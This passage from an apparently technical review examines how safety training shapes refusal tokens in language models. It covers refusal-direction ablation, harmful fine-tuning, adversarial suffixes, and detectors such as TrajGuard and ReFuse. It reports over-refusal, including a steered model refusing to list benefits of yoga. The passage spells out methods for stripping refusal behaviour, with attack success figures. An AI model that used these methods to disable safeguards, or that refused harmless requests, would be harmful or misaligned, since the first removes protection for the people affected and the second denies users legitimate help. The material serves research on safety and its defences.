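| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their answers began with the longest opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", the base models were about as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama 2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests without a supplied opening. The shorter "I apologize" was less reliable, and about one answer in seven was still harmful. The base models had not been trained to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text that a sentence with the longer opening doesn't usually lead into a set of instructions. Safety training can therefore produce a model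 that looks safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far each chat model's next-token distribution was from its base model's at every position of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_k(v)\,\ln\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $k$ in the chat model, and $q_k(v)$ is its probability in the base model. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. In an invented example, there are only two possible tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is about 2.84. If the chat model gives them 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence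 is about 0.02.

The harmful answers came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither model had written the text it was continuing. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. By that measure, a few dozen words into a harmful answer, a chat model predicts the next word much as its base model would. This fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that refusals almost vanish after about 25 tokens of harmful text.

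Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. Hardly any of the written examples a model learns from begin to help with a crime and then stop, because people don't write that way. When a model that already opens with a refusal learns from ratings of its own answers, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it can't learn from the ratings how to continue after such an opening.

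Changes confined to the first tokens are also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers with a staged version, measuring how strongly the model suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 on the paper's scale with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged version. A warning that becomes likely in the middle of an answer may therefore reflect the training method as much as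 what the model represents.

### What a habit still has to detect

Both comparisons favour verbal habit as the explanation for safety tokens. Training adds apologies and caveats, along with greetings and list openers, mainly at the start of a response, and the rest of a refusal follows from ordinary text prediction. This explanation does not require the model to assess harm while it writes the refusal.

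A chat model may open with "I apologize" when asked for something harmful, but not when asked for a cake recipe, so some part of the network must respond differently to the two requests before the first token. The trigger could be a few alarming words or a representation of harm learned from text about crimes, poisons and lawsuits. The GPT-2 version of the MULI detector suggests that some of this distinction exists before safety training, although topic alone could explain that result.

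The base-and-chat comparisons can't identify the trigger because they include only outputs. Qi and colleagues' divergence curves cover only harmful requests, but Lin and colleagues found large early shifts on general instructions too. A large change at the first token therefore partly reflects the model becoming an assistant, whether or not anything about safety changed.

### The refusal direction

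At each layer, a network stores its working state for a token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the space of these vectors that controls refusal. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a wider range than most research on safety tokens covers.

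They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activity at the template markers, the short pieces of text that separate a user's message from the model's answer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each layer and marker gives its own candidate. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that worked best in two tests on further examples, disabling refusal when they removed it and causing refusal when they added it. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every activity vector $\mathbf{x}$ that pointed along it, and to add it, they shifted the activity at one layer:

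$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1.

Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks, it raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen-7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen-72B. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rate rose only from 0% to 4.4% with Meta's default system prompt, which includes safety instructions, but reached 62.9% without that prompt. The models otherwise kept their abilities. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before.

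Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B said it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

In the yoga example, the vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous. Or it may only have forced a refusal, which the model then explained with the usual reason, much as Guanaco gave the number of characters in a story as its reason when SafeDecoding made it apologise. Arditi and colleagues' method can't separate the two, because the models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages reflects both harm and refusal. They acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger".

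The experiments do show that refusal phrases in the output depend on this direction. But Arditi and colleagues selected it for that effect, so they would have chosen it even if it had nothing to do with harm.

They also examined one jailbreak, an adversarial suffix for the smallest Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the model's internal activity pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the activity for harmless instructions. Attention heads carry information between token positions, and the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the adversarial suffix.

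If that result held for other jailbreaks, little of the refusal direction would be left to keep "Sorry" near the top of the ranking. However, the result comes from one suffix on one 1.8-billion-parameter model. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and others had earlier found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings conflict only if the network represents harmfulness and refusal as the same thing.

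Later work also questions whether refusal has just one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much, which the paper attributes to a core of refusal features shared by all 11 kinds. If so, "I'm sorry, I can't open links" and "I'm sorry, I can't help you make a weapon" would draw on some of the same features. Since the first refusal has nothing to do with harm,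 activity in those shared features is weak evidence that harm plays a part in the second.

### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. For Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, they compared activity at the last token of the user's message with activity at the last template marker.

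They began by showing that the markers after the message affect refusal. When they left these markers out, the refusal rate on the same AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

For each position, they averaged the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then placed other requests between these two centres:

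$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, so a positive score means that the activity $h$ is closer to the harmful centre. Zhao, Huang and colleagues average this score over all layers at the end of the message and call the result the model's belief about harmfulness. They calculate its belief about refusal in the same way at the last marker, using centres for refused and accepted requests.

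The model's mistakes are the informative cases. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model accepted fell mostly on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it refused fell mostly on the harmless side. At the last marker, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them.

Each position also gives a direction for steering, and both directions can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94% and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Qwen2 and Llama 2. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they are nearly orthogonal.

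Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement or only triggers a refusal. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer for a harmless request was the word that resembles a refusal. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". On harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

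This is close to the test that a harm state should pass and a refusal trigger should fail, because the effect appears in an answer about harm instead of in an apology. It also shows that the refusal signal makes negative words more likely whatever the question is, while the harmfulness signal can make "Sorry" more likely in an ordinary conversation and "Certainly" more likely when that word means "harmful".

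The result still does not show that the signal tracks harm in every sense. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions from a general-purpose collection, so the harmfulness direction may also encode sensitive topics, and steering towards those topics could be why the model answers "Certainly". Zhao, Huang and colleagues also cite a study by Yeo and colleagues in which internal features for harmfulness often matched dangerous trigger words in the prompt.

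### Harm without refusal, and refusal without harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a detector that marks a request as harmful if the score is above zero. They reported the detector's accuracy on requests that the models had got wrong. The table converts these accuracies into the share of requests that the detector marked as harmful.

| Requests | What the model did | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
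|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an adversarial suffix | Complied | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | Complied | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Harmful, reworded to persuade | Complied | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful, plainly worded | Complied | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | Refused | 0% | 21.5% | 8.4% |

The first and last rows best distinguish the explanations. After an adversarial suffix, the models complied even though the harmfulness signal stayed on the harmful side for nearly every request. In over-refusal, the models produced refusal phrases even though the signal was almost always on the harmless side. So when the harmfulness and refusal signals disagree, the answer follows the refusal signal.

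The last row is also evidence against the idea that the harmfulness signal tracks sensitive topics, because such a signal should have marked most XSTest questions as harmful. But vocabulary does seem to trigger the refusals themselves, as the habit explanation predicts.

The middle rows are less consistent. Persuasion reversed the signal for most requests on Llama 2 and for a quarter on Qwen2, so some jailbreaks seem to work by making the network represent the request as harmless. Rewording may also have made the requests milder. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged none of the persuasive prompts that worked on Llama 2 and only 17.8% of those that worked on Qwen2. On Qwen2, only about half of the templates and plainly worded requests were still scored as harmful. For the rest, the model may just as plausibly have failed to recognise the harm as recognised it without refusing.

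The figures also don't include harmless requests with the same suffixes or templates. A string of gibberish might be closer to the harmful centre just because it is unlike an ordinary instruction. The 100% in the first row would then partly measure how unusual the input is.

After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the message hardly changed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that such training alters surface behaviour but not the model's belief that a request is harmful. But they also found that the refusal representation hardly changed, which complicates their account. If both signals stayed nearly the same while the models stopped refusing, the training must have changed how the network turns those signals into words, including refusal tokens.

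The evidence above doesn't show which signal keeps "Sorry" near the top of a jailbroken model's ranking. A strong harmfulness signal could still be raising it slightly through a weakened refusal signal, or the remaining refusal signal could come from trigger words alone. Researchers could test this by taking jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal high, removing that signal, and checking whether "Sorry" falls in the ranking. The steering tests described above instead use ordinary requests and count refusal phrases or one-word replies.

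### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long text between the request and the answer, which gives the signals more room to change. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that refusal scores drop suddenly just before the answer in weakly trained models. To find the cause, the paper applied the probe separately to each attention head's contribution at that point. A small number of heads, mostly in later layers, pushed the score down.

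When the researchers then switched those heads off, using a cut-off of 3%, the attack success rate fell below 10%. Two unmodified reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had attack success rates of 31% and 32% on a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so something the model does while it reasons seems to contribute to the compliance.

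The high score before the drop could reflect either harm or refusal, so the probe can't establish the paper's interpretation of it as recognition that the request is harmful. The probe's positive training examples were refusals from AdvBench and its negative ones were normal answers to harmless requests, so harm and refusal always occurred together, as they did in Arditi and colleagues' averages. The score at the last few tokens does show that the answer follows the state at the boundary, since a high score earlier in the reasoning didn't prevent compliance.

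The same researchers selected the 700 harmful requests with the largest drops from a pool of about 40,000 examples and fine-tuned on those alone. The success rates on the plain requests fell to 5.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. They take this as a sign that the models could already detect harm and only needed help acting on it. But SafeDecoding's expert learned to refuse from at most 72 examples, so learning from a small training set is weak evidence of what a model knew beforehand. The main comparison also lacks a set of 700 randomly chosen examples.

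*Any-Depth Alignment* gives a clearer example of a model of this type that has information about harm but doesn't refuse. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, inserting the assistant header and waiting for a refusal worked less well than on models with stronger safety training. The model often didn't refuse, but a classifier that read its internal activity at the header still caught nearly every harmful answer. Because the classifier was trained on labelled conversations, this result shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

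### Hidden states while the answer is being written

TrajGuard follows the network's activity from one generated token to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, first mapped two regions, one for harmless and one for harmful content, from the activity on 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. They then measured how far each new token's activity lay from the centre of each region:

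$$d_C(h) = (z - \mu_C)^{\top}\,\Sigma_C^{-1}\,(z - \mu_C), \qquad \hat{P} = d_{\text{benign}}(h) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h)$$

Here $z$ is a compressed version of the activity $h$, $\mu_C$ is the centre of region $C$, and $\Sigma_C$ describes the region's spread, so distance counts for less in directions where the region is wide. The score $\hat{P}$ rises as the activity moves away from the benign region and towards the harmful one.

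The average score was often within the benign range at the end of a jailbreak prompt, then drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote. Vicuna-7B crossed the threshold almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens. Ranking "Sorry" only at the first token would miss what happens later in Llama 2.

The drift doesn't show that the model recognises what it is writing. Liu and colleagues built the harmful region from requests for harmful things, and an answer that explains how to do them covers the same subjects. The activity might move there just as it would move towards a cooking region during a recipe. Liu and colleagues similarly explain that once the model spells out concrete steps, the meaning of the text becomes openly harmful, and a disguise in the prompt no longer hides it.

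TrajGuard's full defence blocked 95% of attacks on average, across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models, with a false-positive rate below 1.5%. This result depends on a judge model as well as the hidden states. When the smoothed score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses and asks the judge whether the text so far is safe. In these tests the judge was the protected model itself, so the model could often identify a harmful answer it was in the middle of writing, but only when asked about it separately.

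*Any-Depth Alignment* seems to contradict the drift. In its test on Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless activity became harder to separate at the latest generated token as the answer got longer, and easier to separate only at an inserted header. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. TrajGuard averages over the last eight tokens and over eight layers chosen because jailbreaks stand out there, while the *Any-Depth Alignment* test used a single token at one layer. Many ordinary tokens, such as "the" or a comma, may carry little information about harm individually. Liu and colleagues' curves are also averages over many answers, so they can drift clearly even if individual answers still overlap.

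A defence can work by using an internal state that does not represent harm. Dang and colleagues projected Llama-3.1-8B's activity for seven kinds of jailbreak into three dimensions and found that some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. The quantity that TERM tracks, how widely the model spreads its attention, can also stay raised during harmless answers. They explicitly describe it as a control signal rather than a label of harmfulness, but using it was enough to stop most of the attacks.

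### Before any token is fixed

Diffusion language models allow an earlier measurement because they start with every position of the answer masked and have an internal state for each position before they choose any words. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues tested whether those states already indicate harm in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026).

The detector ReFuse uses two simple classifiers trained on 1,024 harmful and 1,024 benign requests. One classifier uses the model's activity on the prompt, and the other uses its activity at the masked answer positions. ReFuse takes a weighted average of the two scores and refuses if the result is high enough. The table gives attack success rates for two models and three jailbreaks. PAIR and ReNeLLM also appeared in the tests of decoding-time defences. DIJA was designed for diffusion models and mixes masked positions into the prompt for the model to fill in.

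| Model and attack | No defence | Prompt classifier | Answer-position classifier | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAIR | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| LLaDA, ReNeLLM | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Dream, PAIR | 96.1% | 3.3% | 46.7% | 2.2% |
| Dream, ReNeLLM | 100% | 88.9% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Dream, DIJA | 94.3% | 79.4% | 44.0% | 22.9% |

Across nine sets of harmful prompts, ReFuse reduced LLaDA's average attack success rate from 63.3% to 3.3%. The prompt classifier alone reduced it to 11.3%. LLaDA refused 15.6% of the XSTest prompts with ReFuse and 12.2% with no defense.

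LLaDA under DIJA is the clearest example of a harm signal without a refusal. The model complied with 97.1% of the requests, but a classifier using the activity at the empty answer positions flagged nearly all of them beforehand. The classifier learned from requests labelled by harm and flagged ones that the model then answered, so it can't have been detecting only the state that precedes a refusal. *Beyond Token Positions* likewise found that refusal signals appeared early in most of LLaDA's unsafe answers and then faded. An early signal could explain both results, although neither study traced the same signal from the empty positions to the refusal tokens.

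The opposite happened with Dream under ReNeLLM, where the answer-position classifier flagged none of the prompts that led to harmful answers. ReNeLLM hides each request in a task, and Dream may have treated that task as harmless. It may also have represented the harm in a form that a classifier trained on ordinary requests couldn't detect.
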